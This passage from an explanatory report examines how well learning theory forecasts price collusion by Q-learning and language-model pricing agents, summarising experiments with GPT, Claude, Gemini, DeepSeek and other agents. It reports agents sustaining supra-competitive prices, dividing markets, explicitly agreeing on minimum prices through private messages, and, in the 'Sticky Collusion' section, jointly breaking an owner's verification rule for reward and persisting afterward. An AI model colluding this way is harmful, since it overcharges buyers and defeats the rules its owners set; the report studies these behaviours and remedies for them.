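This is not a fair test of either theory, because both assume constant exploration and Calvano's sellers gradually stop exploring. Den Boer and colleagues found that a constant exploration rate of 10% can lead to substantially less collusion in the two-price market, as the boundary predicts. The extra prices may also matter, because having fifteen lets a seller undercut by one small step and lets its rival punish it mildly, which is impossible with two.

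The formulas are also hard to extend because they require listing every case. With fifteen prices, Banchio and Mantegazza's four regions become 225 for two sellers and 50,625 for four sellers (computed here), and the equations change at every boundary between regions. Meylahn and Schäfer's method requires a list of equilibria. With two prices and a one-round memory, den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of strategies by computer, but with three prices there are 387,420,489 pairs.

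Adding sellers also changes what the programs can learn. The table keeps Calvano and colleagues' fifteen prices, one-round memory and exploration schedule. Its third column, computed here from their formula, shows how many times random exploration alone would update each Q-value over an unlimited period.

| Sellers | Q-values per seller | Random updates per Q-value | Profit gain Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
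| 2 | 3,375 | 21 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 50,625 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 759,375 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

With four sellers, random exploration would never reach most of the table, so many Q-values probably stay at or near their starting values. The equations average over many updates of each Q-value, so they poorly describe one that the program updates once or never. A forecast for such a market therefore depends heavily on the starting values the programmers chose.

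Some results hold for any number of prices. Banchio and Mantegazza's elimination argument applies to sellers that update every price, and Xu and Zhao's long-run theorem applies to sellers of identical goods without memory. In other cases, a forecaster who has the actual program and a good model of demand would do better to simulate the market, which took Calvano and colleagues only a few seconds of computing time per session. The equations can help the forecaster choose which settings to vary, starting with the update rule, the exploration schedule and what each seller remembers.

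## What pricing experiments with language-model agents have found

Calvano's Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices. Sellers that run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions, can reach high prices within a few hundred periods. These sellers have no Q-values, and nobody sets their learning rate α or exploration rate ε, so a forecaster has no numbers to put into the earlier equations. Most evidence about their prices comes from simulated markets.

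### How a language model sets a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built a pricing agent that several later studies copied or adapted. In each period, the agent's program sends the model a prompt containing:

- the goal, in ordinary language, such as maximising the user's long-run profit
- the cost of each unit and a ceiling on the price
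- a record of the last 100 periods, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit
- the notes that the model wrote in the previous period about its plans and what it has learned

The model replies with its observations, new notes that replace the old ones, and a price. The program then calculates sales from a demand formula hidden from the model, adds the result to the record and sends the next prompt. The model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, do not change, and each call is independent of the last, so the agent can learn from experience only by reading the record and its notes.

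When GPT-4 priced alone as a monopolist, it settled on the best price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them between periods.

An LLM's temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. Unlike τ in Boltzmann exploration, it does not tie the probability of a price to an estimate of that price's payoff.

### GPT-4 in Calvano's market

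Fish and colleagues put two of these agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the one-shot Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Both agents used GPT-4 (the 0613 version), and each run lasted 300 periods, which is less than two weeks at one price change an hour. Calvano's Q-learners needed at least 400,000 periods, which would take more than 45 years at the same rate (computed here).

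The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore different strategies. The profit prompt also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperating with the competitor or punishing it.

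Prices over the last 50 periods were above the Nash level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain Δ was about 0.55 (computed here from the average profit). With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price. Profits with this prompt were close to the monopoly level.

The wording of the undercutting prompt seems to have changed which considerations its agents acted on rather than what they knew about demand. Fish and colleagues checked this by asking new agents whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Agents with either prompt said yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

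When one seller used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the Nash price. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. To choose a prompt against a rival using the profit prompt, a firm would have to compare its profit from undercutting with what it would earn if both used the profit prompt, rather than with its rival's profit.

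Prompt wording also had a large effect in auctions. Fish and colleagues simulated two bidders in a first-price auction. Bidders told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for bidders told that higher bids win more often.

An instruction to care less about the future had almost no effect on prices. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs instead of 1.689. Among Calvano's Q-learners, cutting the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35 removed most of the profit gain. The two tests are not equivalent, because the prompt gave no number and an agent could have read it as a very mild preference. But the agents also mentioned price wars in their plans more often than under the original prompt, the opposite of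 what an economist would expect from impatient sellers.

### Do these agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for the reason behind the high prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from the main experiment, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its price, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the agent's written plan changed the price it set. They returned each run to an early period, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased the agent's other notes and asked for a new price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Both tests erased the other notes, so that step alone can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

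Fish and colleagues also measured how each agent's price followed its competitor's. With the profit prompt, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 predicted that the agent would cut its own price by about 0.01 in the next period, and this effect faded over several periods. With the undercutting prompt, the response was a fifth as large. They consider this consistent with agents rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

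The competitor's response looks too weak to work as a punishment, though. Suppose both agents charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.65 for a single period. The cut earns it an extra 11% of a normal period's profit. If the competitor responds as the estimates for the profit prompt predict, the later loss is only about 5% (computed here from the estimates and the demand formula), so undercutting would be profitable even for a seller that values future profit as much as present profit. The estimates average over price changes of every size, so they may understate the reaction to a large cut. A forced price cut like Calvano's would be a better test.

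The agents might therefore be avoiding a price war that their competitor would never start. They would then resemble the Q-learners that keep a high price because they never try undercutting, although the LLM agents' reluctance seems to come from training on text. Fish and colleagues do not determine what in the training data produces it.

### Other models with the same prompt

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72, and average profits were 43% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level (computed here). If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, profits would have been 89% of the way. So in some runs the sellers must have charged very unequal or changing prices, or prices so high that they reduced profits.

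Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, though prices were much lower this time. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price, and 29% of runs ended above it.

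The wording effect had the same direction in DeepSeek-V3.1 as in GPT-4, but the price levels differed. A forecaster who took the GPT-4 result as typical of LLM agents would have been wrong about both later models.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with an equilibrium model in which two sellers use grim trigger. A less patient seller has more reason to cut its price, and a seller with poor information about its rival cannot reliably detect a cut, so its threat to punish one is not credible. Differences in patience or information should therefore make high prices harder to sustain.

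They tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights. They set each agent's patience by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
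| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Patience mattered a great deal here, unlike in Fish and colleagues' discounting test. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the models were different and a stated horizon is a more definite instruction than a general preference for early profit.

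Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience themselves disrupt coordination. I don't think the numbers show that.

The mixed pair's 10% is close to 11%, the midpoint between the patient pair's 22% and the short-sighted pair's 0%. Replacing one patient agent with a short-sighted one therefore lowered prices about as much as averaging the two matched pairs would predict.

The jump to 36% with three sellers is also hard to interpret, because adding sellers lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price, which leaves more room for prices to rise. In Calvano's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price with two sellers, 46% with three and 54% with four (computed here). In such a market, a 36% rise with three sellers would be only slightly closer to monopoly than a 22% rise with two. The fall with four and five sellers is clearer evidence that the number of sellers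 matters.

Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the final price, but the agents took much longer to settle on it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

### Markets with several model families

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets of four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Demand took the same form as in Calvano's market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee shortened Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and showed each agent the last 20 periods. The experiment covered every single-model market, every pairing of two models with two sellers each, and one market with all four models. Each market was run 20 times for 200 periods.

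| Model used by all four sellers | Profit gain Δ |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | none |

The GPT-5 nano sellers were not competing. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, which drove buyers away. If all four sellers charged about 2.71, they would earn no more than at the Nash price, but buyers would pay twice as much (computed here). A regulator who looked only at profits would therefore miss the overpricing.

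These results also limit what we can conclude from Keppo and colleagues' finding about the number of sellers, because four sellers may be enough to undermine high prices with one model but not with another. In their study, four DeepSeek-R1 agents raised prices by 11%. Four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that all charged the same price would have to charge at least 33% more than the Nash price to reach a Δ of 0.79 (computed here).

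Lee compared mixed markets with the average of the single-model markets they combine, which separates the effect of mixing from that of averaging. Overall, mixing made no significant difference to collusion. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than that average, and markets with Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled highest, whereas Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. The market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT-5 nano sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

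In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini was the model that raised prices, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini lowered its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where the leader bears the cost of a high price and the followers sell more.

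If firms chose a model by comparing profits in markets where sellers use different models, they would tend to switch to DeepSeek. But profits are much lower when every seller uses DeepSeek than when every seller uses Claude or Gemini. The choice of model could therefore also be a prisoner's dilemma, and prices might fall as firms switched.

The experiment covers only cheap models with little or no reasoning. It doesn't tell us how the same providers' strongest models would price.

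### The same model in a different program

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the program around the model can determine whether prices are high or competitive. They studied sellers of identical goods, for whom the Nash price is close to cost and high prices should be hard to sustain.

Agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues see the full record of both sellers' prices and choose one price every period. These agents still sustained high prices against each other. Another design calls the model only once every 25 periods. The model reads a summary of the market and returns a probability for each price on a list, and the program draws the next 25 prices from those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive price.

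The two designs differ in several ways, including the form of the history, the output and the time between calls, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference matters most. Bichler and colleagues suggest that the full record makes it easy for agents to notice and maintain a shared high price. With a summary, the agent learns mainly from its own profits, and each failed attempt at a high price shifts probability towards lower prices.

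They also found that a simple rule explains how the cheaper agents update. Each agent keeps most of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to recently profitable prices and tries only a few prices above its current range. This helps forecasting because researchers can analyse an explicit rule in ways they can't analyse a language model.

Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that chose a single price based on the full record with one that returned probabilities and could not see its rival's prices. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to charge just below it. The first then occasionally returned to the price ceiling or briefly cut its price to win customers. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them well above cost. This pattern differs from the usual outcome of either design and resembles the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's market with 25 prices.

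### Dividing markets and talking openly

Sellers can also reduce competition by staying out of each other's markets. Suppose two firms each make goods A and B. The first firm's unit costs are 2 for A and 3 for B, and the second firm's are the reverse. In each market, the price is 10 minus the total quantity sold. In the Cournot equilibrium, both firms sell both goods, each good costs 5, and each firm earns 13. If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, both prices rise to 6 and each firm earns 16. Either firm could then earn another 2.25 by also selling the other good, so dividing the markets is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. These figures were calculated for this report.

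Lin and co-authors found in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents divided markets like this without communicating. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Institutional AI* (2026). According to Lee, these were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues classed the outcome of half of the 90 runs without any intervention as severe collusion, and the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs.

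Forecasters who track only prices in a single market can miss market division. Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learning advertisers reached a similar division by learning not to bid on each other's best keywords.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each pursuing its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents could message each other privately, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is ordinary price-fixing rather than tacit collusion, and existing competition law can readily be applied to it if investigators can find the messages.

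When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but its account gives no price levels. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so we can't conclude from price matching alone that buyers overpaid.

Anthropic also found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one programming task, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff. The equations for Q-learners assume that agents explore independently. Copies of one model may break that assumption, and the prisoner's dilemma result suggests that their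 similar choices can destroy cooperation as well as create it.

### How far Q-learning theory explains these results

The clearest mismatch between LLM agents and the fluid approximation is speed. After 300 periods, a Q-learner on Calvano's schedule still chooses 99.9% of its prices at random (computed here). In Bichler and colleagues' market, sellers that used standard learning rules and observed only their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices. The fluid approximation describes the average effect of many small updates, but an LLM agent's prices can settle before enough updates have occurred for that average to apply.

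The mechanism is probably different too. Spontaneous coupling between ε-greedy agents depends on out-of-date estimates for the action they rarely play. GPT-4 agents could say that undercutting increases sales before they had seen any market data, and in their plans they treated price wars as something to avoid. Much of what determines their prices is therefore in place at the start, so the starting point in the equations matters more relative to the path. A forecaster could easily learn something about that starting point by giving a model the prompt with an empty history and recording its opening prices. In Lee's experiment, the model with the highest opening prices also settled at the highest prices.

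LLMs also require researchers to measure each model separately, which is new. Two Q-learning programs with the same settings and starting values behave alike on average, whoever wrote them, but four LLMs given the same prompt in the same market produced profit gains ranging from 0 to 0.79.

LLM agents look more worrying than Q-learners when the competing sellers have not trained together. Calvano's trained sellers lost most of their profit gain when they were paired with new partners, which supported the objection that Q-learners collude only after an unrealistically long period of training together. That objection applies much less to LLM agents, which raised prices without joint training even when they had different prompts and, often, different models.

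Mixing LLM agents with Q-learners kept prices low. Keppo and colleagues report prices 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped updating and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning. They argue that prices stayed low because Q-learners cannot interpret the price signals that LLM agents send. The runs may also have been too short, since 1,000 periods give a Q-learner very little time to adapt to a new rival.

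Firms have a reason to use LLM agents even where collusion fails. Bichler and colleagues found that LLM agents earned more than standard learners by adapting faster and undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against learners that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts that these learners will compete.

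### Attempts to bring prices down

The simplest remedy, telling the agents not to collude, has had mixed results. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Cournot markets, a ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. Garra found that a warning lowered the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but left some above the Nash level. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion. As with price levels, a forecaster would have to test the particular model to predict the effect.

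Changing the agents' profits worked better. Garra subtracted expected damages from them, based on Joseph Harrington's model of cartels under antitrust enforcement. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine has no effect on it. With damages subtracted, the profit prompt produced prices close to the Nash level, and the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. Like Norman's tax on learning firms, the scheme requires someone to estimate how far prices exceed the competitive level.

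Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a separate program to enforce a public rulebook, which listed what counted as evidence of coordination, the penalties and how a firm could return to good standing. One part of the program checked market outcomes against the rules, and another applied the penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The agents could see the rules and were also penalized for breaking them, but the failure of the written ban suggests that the penalties caused most of the drop.

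Garra's most effective measure was to add another active seller, a random entrant. Prices with both prompts then fell below the Nash level for the enlarged market. Buyers gain at first, but when all sellers charge less than the Nash price, each could earn more by raising its own price. A more capable model might do this, so the low prices may not last when firms upgrade their software.

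## Testing whether language-model agents adapt as the equations assume

Most of the forecasts for Q-learners rest on four assumptions. Agents change their behaviour in small steps, the payoffs they receive drive those changes, a known rule determines how often they explore, and a compact state, such as a table of Q-values, contains everything about the past that affects their next move. A forecaster can check these assumptions by reading a Q-learner's code, but has to test them for an LLM agent, which starts with habits from training and can reason about a game before playing it. During play, payoffs can affect the LLM agent's choices only through the text in its prompt.

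### Contributing when it cannot pay

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between payoffs and behaviour in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*, which is given in the prompt.

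If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is 36 at *p* = 0.1 and 4 at *p* = 0.9. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and by contributing exactly the target amount when *p* is above 1/2. Contributing nothing is also a Nash equilibrium at every level of risk, because no player can reach the target alone.

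At *p* = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing costs the player money and helps nobody. Neither caution nor concern for the group can explain a contribution in this case.

The table shows the average total contribution per player when copies of one model filled all six places. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. For the last three columns, Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash mattered.

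| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
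| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even at zero risk. Four also contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk level. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups met the target at *p* = 0.9 and none did at *p* = 0.1.

Models with similar average contributions can play very differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 in almost every round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target, on average in about the seventh round. Each player then contributed another 13 units for no benefit.

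At zero risk, neutral wording alone made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated the pointless contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Sellers' prompts usually state a profit goal, so the zero-risk result with the original prompt probably overstates how far a pricing agent would ignore payoffs. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the equal share at high risk.

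Huynh and colleagues also asked the agents, in separate calls, which of two plans had the higher average payoff: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. The agents' answers changed with the risk, but their contributions barely did, at 20.1 units when *p* = 0.1 and 20.3 when *p* = 0.9. This mismatch is weaker evidence than the contributions at zero risk, because a very cautious player might still choose a certain 20 over a 90% chance of 40. It does show that a forecaster cannot predict how these agents will play by asking them which plan has the higher average payoff.

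### Responding to partners more than to stakes

In another 1,000 games, one LLM agent played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the agent cannot reach the target alone, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the agent, so its best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. If they always contribute 2, or copy the group's average, its best response is to contribute nothing when the risk is low and the equal share when the risk is high.

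No model consistently played the best response. The agents did so in only 186 games, and in all of these the best response was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

The agents did not know that their partners followed a script, so contributing in the early rounds could have been a sensible way to learn about them. Contributions after the outcome was settled are harder to defend. Beside partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B put in 12.1 units and Grok 4.20 put in 11.1 after the target had become unreachable, while the other three models put in 0.2 or less. (The prompt did not show the running total, so some of the waste may come from bad arithmetic.)

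The models did adapt to their partners in simpler ways. Across games with partners who contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. The level of risk, including any effect that depended on the partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player that always chose the best response. An equation in which payoffs drive behaviour would therefore miss most of what these agents responded to.

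### Which learning rule fits

A forecaster could still look for a different learning rule that fits. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared two candidate rules in 432 simulations of a coordination game. Sixteen agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash met in pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

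The first rule, reinforcement, favours letters that have paid off for the agent itself. The second, fictitious play, estimates how often partners choose each letter and picks the best response. If an agent that remembers two interactions chose M and then P, and both partners chose Y, fictitious play picks Y, while reinforcement only lowers the ratings of M and P, leaving Y tied with seven other letters (computed here).

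At every memory length, fictitious play assigned higher probability to the agents' choices. But the agents were prompted to use their history to pick the letter most likely to succeed, which is close to telling them to use fictitious play.

Fictitious play fails in the collective-risk game at zero risk. Contributing then loses money whatever a player believes about its partners, so fictitious play with little noise predicts almost no contributions. Beliefs don't matter in the shared-pool game either, because defecting always earns 0.2 more at *g* = 1.8. An agent that combined fictitious play with Boltzmann exploration at τ = 0.1 would cooperate 12% of the time from the first round (computed here). Agents with a trained habit of contributing might cooperate far more. Fictitious play may therefore describe LLM agents best when the options are arbitrary, like letters, and training has given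 them no reason to prefer one.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,099 LLM agents in two games. In one, the agents played an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program that adapted to them played an employer who chooses whether to inspect. With an ordinary prompt, a reinforcement rule fit the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 better than the other rules tested, but simulations using the fitted rule did not reproduce the agents' play. DeepSeek agents worked in 1.4% of rounds, while the fitted rule worked in 66%. A rule can therefore fit better than its alternatives and still be useless for forecasting, if all of them describe the agents poorly.

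The best-fitting rule also changed with the prompt. When Sohail and colleagues asked the agents to predict the employer's choice first, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best, while GPT-4.1 shifted to a more sophisticated rule that also accounts for how the employer will react. Part of this shift was built into the design, because the agents only predicted the employer's choice, and the researchers then counted the best response to that prediction as the agents' own choice.

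*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that LLM agents can learn without changing their weights if they update their beliefs about an opponent's strategy from its moves and eventually respond well to those beliefs. Under its assumptions, agents that play forever end up following a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They could still play poorly over ten rounds. The result also would not determine the price, because patient sellers can sustain both competitive and monopoly prices in equilibrium.

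### Exploration and step size

The exploration rate of an LLM agent can change greatly with the task and the prompt. In rounds one to nine, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed an amount other than 2 less than once per thousand decisions. An ε-greedy agent with three options and ε = 0.1 would choose something other than its preferred option about 67 times per thousand decisions (computed here). Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, chose almost evenly among the ten letters when Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave it no history. Sohail and colleagues' DeepSeek agents switched between working and shirking in 0.4% of rounds with the ordinary prompt and in 39% when the agents first predicted the employer's choice.

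The model's temperature setting does not solve the problem. At temperature zero, sets of ten games with identical settings contained an average of 5.5 different sequences of play, compared with 6.6 at a temperature of 0.7. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the model service, which doesn't return identical text even at zero. A forecaster would have to measure how often an agent tries each action in the actual task. If the agent almost never departs from its habit, its actions give the equations very little variation to average over.

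LLM agents may also change their behaviour in large steps. An agent that remembers two interactions replaces half of its evidence after each new one, while an agent that gives equal weight to 100 past periods replaces 1% (computed here). The longer record could produce gradual change if the agent used all of it evenly. But an LLM agent also reads instructions and messages, and one sentence can change its behaviour at once.

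### A habit that outlasts its reward

The fourth assumption is that a compact state can summarise the past. With ten letters, an agent that remembers ten interactions could have any of 10²⁰ histories (computed here). Fictitious play reduces each history to ten frequencies. This works only if the rest of the history doesn't affect what the agent does.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested which parts of the record matter. Two agents each check a piece of code for errors and then judge whether the other did its check correctly. Under the rules, an agent may accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but each log has at least 2,000 characters and each message can have only 200. Agents that follow this rule must therefore always reject. However, agents are rewarded for correct judgements, so accepting good work based on a summary usually earns a higher reward.

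Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept anyway, so the term here means jointly breaking the owner's rule rather than setting a high price. The rule is impossible to satisfy, so it is fairly reasonable for the agents to start doing this. The experiment is more useful for showing what makes them continue. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model at the point where a pair had accepted each other's work twice, then continued the same histories under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting.

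| Change after the habit formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, stated reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

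Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted each other's work. In one run, a DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

The silent stop is a weak test of payoff-driven change, since a Q-learner that received no more payoffs would keep its old Q-values too. The notice is a better test because the agents could read that accepting no longer earned anything, but rejecting earned nothing either, so they lost nothing by continuing to accept.

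Cahyono also tried deducting 10 points for each improper acceptance while the reward continued. Pairs of the three models still accepted in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes. If all the work is correct, both agents earn 10 points by accepting and zero by rejecting, even after the deduction. An agent that rejects alone gains nothing (computed here), so these acceptance rates don't necessarily show indifference to payoffs. Adding a message that named the violation changed GPT-6-Luna's behaviour much more than the deduction had, with its pairs accepting in only 19% of episodes, while the other two models stayed above 80%.

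The agents adjusted their verdicts when conditions changed, rather than simply repeating earlier ones. Cahyono took histories from before the habit formed, which were full of rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Of the next 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances. Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents with the habit also rejected faulty work almost as reliably as new agents did.

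For GPT-6-Luna, the memory of past rewards seems to matter most. In a pilot with five histories, agents that remembered only the last five episodes accepted each other's work in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents with full memories stayed at 72% throughout. Past rewards can therefore keep driving an LLM agent's choices for as long as they remain in its memory. The equations would need to track what the agent still remembers, and models differ in which parts of that memory matter.

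Replacing one agent helps distinguish an individual agent's habit from behaviour that depends on the pair. After the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of its new partner's work, although the new partner always rejected. When the reward continued and the new partner ran on a different model, the habit returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their profit gain after a change of partner and then recovered it.

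These results come from one kind of task. In a small pilot with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had ended nearly stopped the habit: both agents accepted in 1 of 25 episodes. The effect of memory length can also depend on the network. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's coordination game, agents with longer memories settled more slowly in well-connected networks but faster in networks with tight clusters, where several letters usually remained in use.

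### Revising prompts

Even if an agent barely adapts during a conversation, payoffs can still change its behaviour by leading its owner to revise the prompt or switch to another model, or by leading the provider to retrain the model. These processes change different things, so they need different equations.

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, automated the revision of prompts. Two sellers based on GPT-5.2 compete in a market for 30 periods. Both use the same basic prompt, which asks them to maximise profit, plus a block of extra guidance that is empty at first. Each round of revision works as follows:

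- The sellers play in four markets with different demand, using the same guidance.
- A language model reads the record of one seller in one market and rewrites the guidance.
- It repeats this for the other seven records, starting each time from the latest version.
- The sellers begin the next round with the final version.

Tian ran three rounds, or 24 rewrites in all (computed here). The guidance could not contain specific prices, and Tian prohibited using it for secret messages. By the third round, the guidance was to keep a steady discount relative to the rival, avoid equal prices and back away from prices at which sales suddenly fell. An earlier version also included advice to raise prices as rivals raised theirs. Prices became more stable, including in four new markets.

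Total profit did not change significantly. The distance between each seller's profit and its monopoly profit did fall between the start and the third round (*p* = 0.0303), but this can happen without any increase in prices. If monopoly profit is 50 each and the sellers earn 60 and 30, the distances add up to 30. If they earn 45 each, total profit is still 90, but the distances add up to only 10. The sellers were already charging prices above the competitive level before the first revision, so the revisions' clearest effect was to make the outcome steadier and more equal.

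The design also differs from tacit collusion between independent firms, because both sellers receive the same guidance and the model that revises it aims to raise their combined profit. This resembles one owner managing both sellers, or a shared vendor working for both. Two firms that revised their prompts separately might instead learn to undercut each other.

The replicator equation does not describe Tian's algorithm, because the algorithm keeps one prompt instead of a set of competing ones and adopts each rewrite without first checking whether it raises profit. The equation would fit better if each firm kept several prompts, used the profitable ones more often and occasionally added a rewritten version. Selection would then act on the prompts, and rewriting would be the source of mutation.

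### Retraining and switching models

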